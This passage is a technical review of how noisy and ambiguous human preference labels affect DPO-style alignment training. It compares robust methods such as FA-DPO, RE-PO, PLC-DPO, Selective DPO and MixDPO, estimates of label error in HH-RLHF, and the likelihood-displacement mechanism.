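Flipping labels at random is a convenient but unrealistic way to simulate mistakes, because human errors follow patterns. People may favour long answers, tire of difficult ones or misread part of the instructions. Xu and colleagues see no basis for assuming that annotation errors are independent of what people are annotating.

The difference matters because random flips do little damage to the direction of the weights (how much each quality counts relative to the others), so there is little for any method to repair there. In the simulations, plain DPO's direction was off by an average of 0.383 radians under random flips, and RW-DPO's by 0.378. The robust methods improved the estimate mainly by correcting its scale.

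In another set of simulations, the chance of a flip rose with a quality that did not affect the true preference. When that quality had a lopsided distribution, with a few pairs far from the average, the flips did distort the direction. The next table gives the average error over flip rates from 10% to 40%. The last column shows how an error of that size could change the weights given to candour and kindness if people actually weigh them equally.

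| Method | Error in direction, in radians | Weight of the undervalued quality relative to the other |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.153 | 0.73 |
| DPO | 0.591 | 0.20 |
| RW-DPO | 0.566 | 0.22 |

RW-DPO came closest to the right direction but barely improved on DPO. It helped somewhat when 10% of the labels were flipped, reducing the error from 0.277 to 0.242. At 40%, every method was off by more than a radian. The test was also generous, because the researchers tuned each method on a separate set of labels known to be correct.

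The robust methods fail here because the patterned flips also distort the model these methods use to find errors. A minority of annotators who sincerely valued the extra quality would produce the same kind of labels. In that case, the unrepaired "error" would be part of what people wanted, and a method that recovered the original direction would do so by discarding those annotators' preferences.

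Xu and colleagues designed their method, FA-DPO, for label errors that follow a pattern. For each pair, it uses features such as response length to estimate the probability that the label was flipped, and reverses the label when that probability is high enough. To test it, they gave each pair a flip score based on features of its text and flipped the label of every pair that scored above a threshold. A model given only the response lengths could predict most of the variation in these scores.

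These flips did much more damage than random ones. On UltraFeedback, DPO's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 55.4% with 30% of labels flipped. With 40% flipped, it was 51.9%, barely better than guessing, while FA-DPO's accuracy stayed at 70.8%. On Golden HH at the same flip rate, FA-DPO scored 98.8% and DPO 58.6%. The DPO model trained on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped still beat the starting model on 64% of prompts, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3. A model can therefore have a respectable win rate even when it has learned almost nothing about the labelled preferences.

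FA-DPO succeeds where the simulated methods failed because its designers knew that length helped to determine the flips and let the method use length to look for errors. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* notes that FA-DPO's guarantee holds only if its model of the errors is correct. FA-DPO also depends on an initial warm-up stage. With 20% flips on Golden HH, its accuracy was between 77% and 85% without the warm-up, and between 97% and 99% with it.

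A developer with real data has to decide whether such a pattern is an error. Suppose people want short replies to be direct but long ones to be warm. Their labels on long replies would contradict what a model had learned from short ones, and FA-DPO could treat this as a run of flipped labels and reverse a real preference. The flip tests on UltraFeedback also leave out close calls, because Xu and colleagues removed pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less before flipping any labels. This cut the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400.

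### Planted ties

Cho and colleagues ran one of the few tests that specifically target close calls. They replaced up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback with pairs whose two responses had exactly the same score, so the label between them was arbitrary. They compared PLC-DPO and RE-PO with DPO trained on the same mixture, averaging the win rates over three sets of prompts.

| Share of planted ties | RE-PO against DPO | PLC-DPO against DPO |
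|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.8% | 58.3% |
| 10% | 44.9% | 59.7% |
| 20% | 51.3% | 64.4% |
| 30% | 51.6% | 68.5% |

*RE-PO* has no category for ties. It estimates the chance that each label is correct from the model's margin and from how often the annotator seems to be right, then trains on both the label and its opposite, weighted by that estimate. When the margin is zero, the estimate is just the annotator's reliability. If that is 90%, the net weight towards the label is 0.4, compared with 0.5 under DPO, so an arbitrary label on a tie still has most of the effect it would have under DPO.

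That helps to explain why RE-PO ends up so close to DPO, but it doesn't explain the whole gap between RE-PO and PLC-DPO. PLC-DPO led by 16.9 points with 30% ties and by 11.5 points with none, so the ties account for only about a third of its final lead. The win rates also rose partly because the opponent, DPO, was training on more and more arbitrary labels. Cho and colleagues note that PLC-DPO's own performance did not improve steadily as the ties increased. RE-PO does better in its inventors' tests, where it raised win rates by up to 7.0 points.

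PLC-DPO's special treatment of ties may not explain its results either. When Cho and colleagues removed it and trained on ordinary UltraFeedback labels, the average win rate fell by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.4 points when they removed the ability to reverse labels. Since the scores identify the planted ties in advance, it would be useful to compare PLC-DPO with DPO trained on the remaining 70% of the pairs, to see whether PLC-DPO's treatment of ties is any better than leaving them out.

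An exact tie is also the only close comparison where pulling the model towards indifference cannot do harm. If people split 55:45, the same pull erases a slight but real preference, and a judge that compares the overall quality of answers would barely detect the loss.

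## Measurements of label error in real preference datasets

Nobody knows which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so every estimate of its error rate comes from comparing the labels with something else, such as another annotator's labels or a model's predictions. The often-quoted figure of 20–40% noise measures disagreement, which could easily be that high even if nobody ever clicked on the wrong response.

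### Where the 20–40% comes from

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, give this range and support it with a table of ten published results. They call a label noisy if it disagrees with the ground truth, such as an expert's preference. Only one result is for human labels, with 19–37% noise among crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Five are for AI judges, with 15% to about 41% noise, and four are for reward models, with error rates of 21–37%.

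Most results for AI judges and reward models are scored against human labels as the truth, so they can't show that the labels are wrong. They don't show that the models are wrong either, because if people split 75:25 on every pair, a reward model that always picked the response most people preferred would still contradict a quarter of the labels.

Gao and colleagues' experiments also count honest disagreement as noise. They treat a large reward model's ranking as correct and simulate annotators who depart from it. One simulated annotator picks a response with probability σ(d/γ), where d is that response's reward minus the alternative's, and a larger γ makes the choice more random. At γ = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model with no mistakes added. Going by the settings they list, this annotator at γ = 1 would have a noise rate of about 21% on summaries of Reddit posts and 29% on Anthropic's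 dialogues, provided the reward model's scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale.

The distinction between random flips and noise that falls mainly on close pairs may not matter much for predicting how well DPO will do. Experiments found no significant difference in the damage from the two when the overall rates were equal. But a developer who wants to correct labels needs to know how many are mistakes.

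### What agreement between people can reveal

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* cites two early agreement rates. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

If a share p of people prefer response A, two people chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Suppose every pair splits 75:25 and nobody slips, meaning that nobody marks the response they like less. Two annotators then agree 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 62.5% of the time, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. OpenAI's figure corresponds to a split of about 84:16 on every pair. Very different populations can produce the same rate:

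| Population | Two annotators agree | Labels that are slips | Labels that a judge siding with the majority would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair splits 75:25 and nobody slips | 62.5% | 0% | 25% |
| Everyone has the same preferences, but slips on a quarter of the pairs | 62.5% | 25% | 25% |
| People are unanimous on a quarter of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and nobody slips | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |

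An agreement rate limits how often annotators can slip. If they slip independently at the same rate e on every pair, they must disagree at least 2e(1 − e) of the time, so e is at most about 25% for Anthropic's figure and 16% for OpenAI's. Both figures are also compatible with no slips at all.

Labels that contradict a known reward aren't necessarily mistakes. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares people's choices with the known reward for two versions of a task in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen. The choices contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in one version and 55% in the other. The paper calls these labels exceptionally noisy, but random clicking would contradict the reward only half the time. Unless the excess is due to chance, people were judging something other than what the reward measured.

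### Six figures for one dataset

Researchers have examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, more than most preference datasets. It has about 161,000 training pairs.

| Source of the estimate | What the labels were compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its researchers' choices against its crowd workers' | 37% disagreed |
| Yeh and colleagues | Majority vote of three people on 160 pairs | 25% "rejected is better", 25% "both are bad" |
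| Liu and colleagues | Four GPT-4 verdicts on each of about 76,000 pairs | 27% opposite, 3% evenly split |
| *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* | Mean margin of ten reward models | About 25% negative |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | Robust fit of one language model | About 25% contaminated |
| Pan and colleagues | Predictions of error-finding software | 39% flagged |

Four of these estimates are at or near 25%, but that doesn't establish 25% as the error rate. The methods may have flagged different pairs, and each could reach 25% even if the data contained no slips.

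*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had three members of the authors' lab relabel 80 helpfulness pairs and 80 harmlessness pairs. Unlike the original workers, they could answer that both responses were good or both bad. The majority preferred the originally rejected response in 25% of pairs, though with only 160 pairs, sampling error puts the range at roughly 18–32%. Leaving out the pairs they called both bad, they contradicted at least a third of the labels on which they had a preference. That is about what one would expect if people split 75:25 on every pair and never chose a response by mistake, since a majority of three would then contradict 33% of single labels. The three agreed only moderately with one another (Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

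**GPT-4 labelling again.** Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, asked GPT-4 for its preference four times per pair and counted a verdict if at least three answers matched. The prompt they print always puts the chosen response first, so if GPT-4 leans towards whichever response it reads first, it contradicted too few labels. Their results for the test sets are more revealing than the total. Among pairs with a clear verdict, GPT-4 contradicted these shares of the labels:

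| Test set | Labels contradicted |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness, original models | 24% |
| Helpfulness, best of several sampled responses | 32% |
| Helpfulness, later models trained with RLHF | 45% |
| Harmlessness | 38% |

Labels may well have become harder to predict between the first helpfulness set and the last because better models more often gave crowd workers two decent answers to choose between. The workers are unlikely to have become almost twice as careless. The harmlessness figure may partly reflect different instructions, since Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally.

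GPT-4 split its four answers evenly on only 3% of the training pairs. Close calls may still be common, because a model can pick the same response every time on a pair that divides people evenly.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, ten reward models had a negative mean margin on 25% of pairs, meaning that on average they scored the rejected response higher. They would probably contradict new labels more often, because they had trained on the labels they were judging. To check the margins, the researchers sorted separate validation pairs by margin, divided them into groups of 500, and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the highest margins, 54.4% in the group near zero, and 16.4% in the group with the lowest.

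The middle figure is good evidence that a margin near zero, averaged over ten trained models, often indicates a close call. The lowest figure is weaker evidence of error than it looks. GPT-4 and the reward models may share biases that people don't have, such as favouring long answers, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Sorting by margin also selects the labels that go furthest against the majority, whether or not they are mistakes. If true margins followed a bell curve centred on zero, wide enough to give 63% agreement with no mistaken labels, the lowest 6% of labels (roughly 500 validation pairs) would all be real minority preferences on pairs where people split at least about 75:25. A judge that always sided with the majority would reject all of these labels, even though none were mistakes.

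**A robust fit.** Fujisawa and colleagues trained the language model Phi-2 on HH-RLHF with Hölder-DPO and estimated the contamination from the fitted model. Let s be the probability that the model gives to each recorded label. Their formula simplifies to

estimated contamination = 1 − mean(s) × mean(s^γ) / mean(s^(1+γ)).

If the model gives 75% of the labels a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0, the estimate is 25%, which is correct if the rest really are errors. But the estimate would also be 25% for the slip-free 75:25 dataset, which contains no errors, because at the default of γ = 2 a model free to fit each pair becomes certain of the majority's choice. Even a model with the exact probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, would yield an estimate of 15% for that dataset.

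The estimate can also be too low. In the film-review experiment, it was accurate when up to 20% of the labels were deliberately flipped, but then levelled off, reaching only 24% when 40% were flipped. On the same data, setting γ to 8 gave an estimate of 44%. The 25% estimate for HH-RLHF therefore depends on the choice of γ as well as on the labels.

**Error-finding software.** Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's confident predictions. It flagged 38.97% of the 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF. There are twice as many samples as pairs, and their reward models score one response at a time, so they apparently ran Cleanlab on individual responses, each labeled "chosen" or "rejected".

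Judging a response on its own is a different and harder task than comparing two. When both responses are bad, the better one is still labeled "chosen", and a classifier that sees only that response can reasonably flag the label as wrong. If 25% of pairs are like this, as Yeh and colleagues found, they could account for flags on 12.5% of all responses even if every comparison were correct.

The results for the other datasets suggest that the program mostly measures how well a response's text predicts its label. It flagged 48% of labels in SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit, where a classifier that had learned nothing would contradict about half. It flagged far fewer in three datasets where responses have individual ratings, with 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback. But small models trained with DPO contradict about a third of unseen UltraFeedback labels,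 so the apparent noise in a dataset depends heavily on the test.

### Asking the same person twice

Comparing one person's answers with their own earlier answers avoids the problem of differing tastes. In a classic 1964 result from political surveys, Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people's answers at different times were only weakly related.

People rarely rate the same item twice in preference datasets, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for near-repeats. People score responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, with a similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 is a perfect match. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

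By that standard, 136 of 683 comparisons in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because it rests on seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt is more harmful than the other, so different ratings are correct. The paper's more detailed breakdown also implies about 370 gaps of more than 15 points, not 240. In the other three pairs, which are a fairer test because both prompts mean the same thing, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

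PRISM also contains exact repeats, in which the same person rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 repeats with inconsistent ratings. One person had rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 cases, had formed one on the spot in 14, and had a genuine but unsettled view in one. The other four looked like confusion or careless reading. These judgments involve guessing a person's state of mind from the content, but they suggest that confusion and careless reading account for only a small share of inconsistent ratings, even glaring ones.

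Ordinary inconsistency in ratings mostly reverses choices between responses with similar average ratings. Suppose repeated ratings differ by more than 15 points one time in five, as in PRISM, and the differences follow a bell curve. Two responses whose average ratings are 5 points apart would then swap places 33% of the time. At 15 points apart they would swap 10% of the time, and at 30 points only 0.5%.

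The real differences included more large jumps than the bell curve predicts. Differences above 15 points would average about 21 under the curve, but they averaged 35 in the 44 exact repeats. Some jumps were large enough to reverse a clear preference, but these were ratings of single items, so how often that happens in pairwise data is unknown. Repeated ratings also don't reveal errors by someone who misunderstands the instructions in the same way every time.

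### Cleaning the labels and training again

If contradicted labels are mostly mistakes, reversing them should produce a better model. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data by training the language model Llama3-8B with DPO on the cleaned data and scoring its answers with a separate reward model. Several methods used a committee of six public reward models to flag labels as wrong. The table gives the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

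| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most of the committee rejects | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove labels that all six reject | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Reverse those labels | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts, ignoring labels | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

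On HH-RLHF, reversing the labels that all six models rejected raised the score by more than removing them did, as one would expect if most of them were backwards. On the other three datasets, reversing rejected labels always lowered the score. Yeh and Li inspected 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and found that many had vague or empty prompts and that some of the labels were correct.

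The scores are a rough guide. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the labels that all six models rejected nearly halved the score, but removing a larger set that included them gave the best score in the column. Much of this variation may be due to chance. The scorer is also a reward model and may favor the same responses as the committee.

A higher score after cleaning doesn't prove that the removed labels were wrong, either. Keeping only the most complex prompts, without looking at the labels, raised the score on HH-RLHF almost as much as reversing the unanimously rejected labels. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't calculate how many good labels each method discards, because nobody knows which labels are right. They found that GPT-4o and the committee disagreed about HH-RLHF labels mainly when the two responses were similar in quality, so the choice of judge affects those pairs most.

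### How many contradicted labels are slips

The bell curve of true margins gives a rough idea of how much apparent label error comes from close pairs. The next table assumes that annotators also slip at some fixed rate, with the width of the curve adjusted so that two annotators still agree 63% of the time. It shows how many labels would go against the majority, and how many of those would be on clear pairs, where at least 90% of annotators prefer the same response.

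| Assumed slip rate | All labels against the majority | Those on clear pairs | Slips among those on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 5% | 28% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 27% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| 15% | 27% | 7.9% | 6.5% |

All four columns of figures are shares of the whole dataset. The total share of contradicted labels barely changes as the slip rate rises from 0% to 15%, so an estimate that 25% or 27% of labels are contradicted is almost no help in working out how many are mistakes. At every slip rate in the table, more than half of the contradicted labels are honest minority choices, and at least 70% are on pairs less clear than 90:10.

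The real distribution of margins is unknown, and annotators may make more mistakes on some pairs than others. HH-RLHF contains some clear errors, as the study-tips pair shows, and the results of reversing unanimously rejected labels suggest that there are many. But attributing the whole 25% to mistakes would mean assuming that people hardly ever disagree about which response is better.

The slip rate does change the number of contradicted labels on clear pairs, which more votes can settle. With 10% slips, HH-RLHF would have about 6,400 of these labels. A developer could have three more people label the pairs whose labels an ensemble of reward models contradicts most strongly, and reverse a label only when all three agree that it is wrong. This would take about 19,000 new labels if the ensemble picked out exactly the right pairs, and more in practice. Where the new votes split, the pair was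 probably closer than the ensemble's margin suggested, and the original label may have been the labeler's real preference rather than a slip.

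## Experiments that train with and without the hard pairs

The most direct way to test whether hard pairs help is to remove them from an ordinary dataset, train on the rest and compare the result with a model trained on all the pairs. Some researchers who tried this got better models by dropping hard pairs, while others got good ones by training on little else. They also define "hard" differently. Most sorted pairs by a model's margins or loss, so they learned more about labels that contradict a model than about pairs that people find close.

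### One tenth at a time

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* sorted the pairs in HH-RLHF by their mean margin across ten reward models and divided them into tenths. It then trained a reward model from scratch on each tenth (about 16,000 pairs) and tested it on validation pairs whose labels GPT-4 had cleaned.

Models trained on the fifth of the data with the lowest margins did worse than guessing. Those trained on the next fifth, where margins were near zero, got about half the pairs right. Each of the remaining tenths produced a useful model, but the best one didn't come from the tenth with the highest margins. Those pairs are so easy that training loss soon fell to almost zero, while validation loss rose.

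Reversing the labels on the fifth of pairs with the lowest margins made those pairs useful for training. The researchers take this as evidence of annotation errors, but sorting by margin also puts honest minority choices in that group. A model trained only on those choices would learn to prefer the less popular response, and reversing the labels would correct that too.

The result for margins near zero is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers trained on each tenth alone. In the candour-and-kindness example, a model trained only on trade-off ties such as (2, −2) would have to guess which response is better when one leads in both qualities. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs could be 50% even if it had learned how much of one quality makes up for a lack of the other. To measure what near-ties add, researchers would have to train on the other pairs with and without them.

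### Dropping the pairs that a model gets wrong

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, removed pairs from a full dataset. To measure difficulty, they split the data in half at random, trained a DPO model on each half and recorded its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the losses. The loss is −log σ(m), so the hardest pairs by this measure are those whose labels most contradict what a model has learned from other pairs.

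Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easiest pairs. The table gives results for UltraFeedback, where they kept half the data. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to favour long answers.

| Training method | Mistral-7B: win rate | Mistral-7B: length-controlled | Llama-3-8B: win rate | Llama-3-8B: length-controlled |
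|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 12.5% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| DPO, labels reversed where a reward model disagrees | 13.1% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| WPO, all pairs with new weights | 23.7% | 24.4% | 22.2% | 23.1% |
| Selective DPO, easiest half | 28.9% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% |

Selective DPO's raw win rate was 16.4 points higher than DPO's with Mistral and 9.8 points higher with Llama. The gains shrank to 12.0 and 6.7 points after controlling for length, because the method tends to produce longer answers. WPO, a DPO variant that reweights pairs without dropping any, achieved about two-thirds of the raw gain with both models.

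Gao and colleagues argue that the harmful pairs are too difficult for the model, not mislabelled. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% in a smaller dataset, Argilla's mix of about 7,000 pairs, performance still dropped once training reached those pairs. This rules out nearly all of these labels being backwards, but a large share could still be wrong, because if half the labels are wrong, reversing all of them leaves half wrong.

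The printed examples suggest that the hard pairs include both correctly labeled pairs and mislabeled ones. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, the labels are correct but the tasks are demanding. One pair involves adding 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and the right answer is chosen over a wrong one. Another requires translating Japanese into Filipino. At the top of the range, some labels are plainly wrong. In one pair, the task is to decide whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a text. The chosen response is a gushing paragraph that never picks one of the options, and the rejected response is "Yes."

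Larger models benefited from more of the hard pairs. Qwen-2.5 models trained on the Argilla pairs from easiest to hardest performed best after 64% of the data at 3 billion parameters, 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. If the extra pairs had mostly been errors, they should not have helped the larger models. Three sizes are too few to predict how a much larger model would behave, but a fixed rule for discarding hard pairs could remove data that a larger model can use.

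None of this is good evidence for discarding pairs that people barely distinguish. Gao and colleagues divided the pairs into easy, medium and difficult, and the gaps in quality between the two responses overlapped heavily across the three groups, whether measured by GPT-4's ratings or a reward model's scores. The pairs that Selective DPO drops are therefore not clearly closer in quality than the ones it keeps.

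Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) retested Selective DPO in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, using GPT-4.1 as the judge, and found a much less consistent benefit.

| Model and data | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: Selective DPO | Length-controlled: DPO | Length-controlled: Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 16.8% | 30.4% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 4.7% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
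| Qwen-2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 3.6% | 5.6% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, Argilla | 12.2% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 3.6% |

Only one of the four raw win rates rose substantially, and that model's length-controlled rate fell slightly. For a version of Llama-3-8B that already followed instructions well, Selective DPO cut the win rate from 20.3% to 1.1%, which looks more like a failed training run than evidence about hard pairs.

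### Dropping a few pairs from each batch

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, drop far fewer pairs. Their method, RAPPO, identifies the pairs in each training batch whose rejected response is at least as likely as the chosen one under the frozen starting model. It discards the few of these with the highest loss and trains on everything else.

In a test on generating text with a desired tone, SimPO, another variant of DPO, had an average reward of 1.554. Discarding at most one pair from each batch of 32 raised the reward to 1.663, discarding up to four raised it to 1.681, and discarding up to eight gave 1.643. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing about 3% of the data. Zhu and colleagues also report that toxicity fell from 6.3% under DPO to 2.3%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness was 34.8% higher than under DPO and the harmlessness score was 21.0% lower.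 They present both changes as gains, so a lower harmlessness score presumably means less harm.

The RAPPO paper describes the discarded pairs as ambiguous, but a high loss means a strongly negative margin, so RAPPO removes contradicted pairs and keeps most close calls. It can also miss obvious errors. The probability of a whole response shrinks with every added word, so by the printed formula a short chosen response nearly always passes the check. RAPPO would almost certainly keep the study-tips pair, whose chosen response is four words long. If the starting model readily gave out home addresses, the pair that favours a short refusal would also pass because the refusal is short, but one that favours a long, careful refusal could fail.

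### Losses in mathematics and truthfulness

A model can get worse at other tasks even when its win rate on chat prompts improves. Gao and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Model | GSM8K: DPO | GSM8K: Selective DPO | TruthfulQA: DPO | TruthfulQA: Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
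| Mistral-7B | 30.4 | 14.5 | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.8 | 80.4 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.8 | 48.8 | 53.5 | 51.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.4 | 43.7 | 57.0 | 54.7 |

Mathematics scores fell for all four models and truthfulness scores for three. Mistral's mathematics score fell partly because the model often gave the right number in a chatty sentence that the scoring program didn't accept. But some of the pairs just beyond the 50% cutoff were evidently worth keeping, because when the researchers kept 60% of the pairs, Mistral's GSM8K score recovered to 28.6 and its TruthfulQA score rose to 57.2, above DPO's.

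Pang and colleagues cite *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) for the claim that filtering out difficult pairs can damage DPO on tests of trustworthiness. Their own results are mixed. Mistral's TruthfulQA score fell from 53.1 with DPO to 46.0 with Selective DPO, but Llama's barely changed, from 53.5 to 53.9.

### Training on the smallest gaps

Qi and colleagues did nearly the opposite of Selective DPO. They computed DPO margins with a Llama-3 model that had already been through preference training, and kept only the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They counted negative margins as smaller than zero, so they first selected the pairs where the model scored the rejected response furthest above the chosen one. Their theoretical argument doesn't cover these pairs, because it assumes that margins are not negative.

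They trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on the selected pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known answers. For Skywork, a dataset with model-generated labels, the accuracies were:

| RewardBench category | All 77,000 pairs | Random 10% | Smallest-margin 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Chat-Hard | 68.9% | 64.3% | 77.9% |
| Safety | 80.1% | 77.8% | 84.5% |
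| Reasoning | 83.5% | 63.4% | 61.4% |
| Overall | 78.1% | 71.9% | 75.9% |

The gain on Chat-Hard is notable because that category contains trick questions and subtle differences. Most of the 22-point fall in reasoning came from having less data, since training on a random 10% lost 20 points. On all four of the paper's main datasets, training on the small-margin pairs gave better safety scores and worse reasoning scores than training on the full set. Overall accuracy was higher than with the full set only on SHP, the collection of preferences from Reddit, and only by half a point.

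For DPO, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4o judge its answers on AlpacaEval 2. Averaged over the four datasets, the length-controlled win rate was 19.2% with the 10% of pairs that had the smallest margins, 18.3% with all the pairs and 18.1% with a random 10%. Training on a random tenth of the pairs therefore worked almost as well as training on all of them, and choosing the pairs with the smallest margins instead added about one point.

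The benefit doesn't seem to come from the most contradicted pairs. On SHP, a reward model trained on the 5% of pairs with the lowest margins scored 62.8% on RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 71.1% for the lowest 15%. Doubling the data would account for some of the first jump, and there was no random 5% for comparison. Still, it would make sense if the pairs with the lowest margins were mostly badly labeled and the useful pairs had slightly higher margins.

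### Close ratings

Pang and colleagues come closer to testing pairs that are hard to tell apart, because they call a pair difficult when an AI rater gave its two responses similar scores. They took three samples of 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with large, medium and small score gaps, and trained Llama-3-8B on each with DPO. The models trained on pairs with smaller gaps performed worse.

Another test used 2,000 pairs whose responses had identical scores, so the rater's scores gave no reason to label either response as better. Llama's win rate fell from 10.2% before training to 6.3% when both responses were good and 7.6% when both were bad. Mistral's rose slightly, from 1.2% to 2.4% and 1.9% respectively. Training only on ties can therefore harm at least some models, although nobody would normally train on such a dataset.

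Their method, MixDPO, keeps the close pairs but trains on them differently. It first uses DPO on the clearer pairs, from the largest gap to the smallest. For the close pairs, it then switches to supervised fine-tuning, which makes the chosen response more likely and ignores the rejected one. Performance depends heavily on how much of the data is used for supervised fine-tuning, as these results for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback show.

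| Pairs used for supervised fine-tuning | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO on all pairs) | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| Closest 7,387 | 36.7% | 14.4% |
| Closest 18,653 | 25.5% | 6.5% |
| Closest 30,653 | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| All pairs, with no DPO | 1.7% | 0.3% |

MixDPO did best when it applied supervised training to only about a tenth of the data. It did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, with a win rate of 16.6% compared with DPO's 20.4%.

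Pang and colleagues compared different treatments of the same close pairs and found that dropping them worked better than continuing with DPO. Supervised training then raised the length-controlled win rate further but slightly lowered the raw win rate. They note that supervised training counteracts DPO's tendency to produce long answers, which could explain both changes.

These results show that the close pairs contain responses worth imitating, but not that their labels contain useful preferences. Supervised training uses the label only to choose which response to imitate, and when both are about equally good, the other might work just as well. A simple check would be to train the model to imitate the rejected responses from the same 7,387 pairs. If it improved as much, the benefit would not depend on which response people or raters slightly preferred.

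### Likelihood displacement

Pang and colleagues think DPO fails on close pairs because of *likelihood displacement*, in which training makes the chosen response less likely. This can happen because DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 5 and the rejected response's by 25. The margin is then 0.1 × (25 − 5) = 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of preferring the chosen response, even though the model has become about 150 times less likely to write it. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than either.

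*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* gives an extreme example with three possible responses, where the training data ranks the first above the second and the starting model never produces the third. DPO can minimize its loss by giving the three responses probabilities of 10%, 0% and 90%, because a zero for the second already makes the margin between the first two infinite. PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, can't produce this result, because its penalty for drifting from the starting model rules out responses that model never produces.

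A little algebra shows why similar responses might be most at risk. Let c be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, meaning the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise it fastest, and let r be the same for the rejected response. A small DPO step moves the parameters along c − r, so the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

chosen: c·c − c·r, and rejected: c·r − r·r.

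If the responses have little in common, c·r is near zero, so the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. If they are very similar, almost any change that makes one less likely does the same to the other. Suppose c has length 1, r has length 1.2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.95. The chosen response changes by −0.14 and the rejected one by −0.30. The margin still grows, but both responses become less likely. Supervised fine-tuning moves along c alone, so a small step always makes the chosen response more likely.

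The mechanism is real, but there is reason to doubt that it explains these results. It should mainly affect pairs with similar text, but Pang and colleagues found that pairs with closer ratings tended to have responses further apart in an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings near each other. They suspect a flaw in the embedding model. If its distances were accurate, many of the closely rated pairs were ties between quite different responses, and such pairs can be informative.

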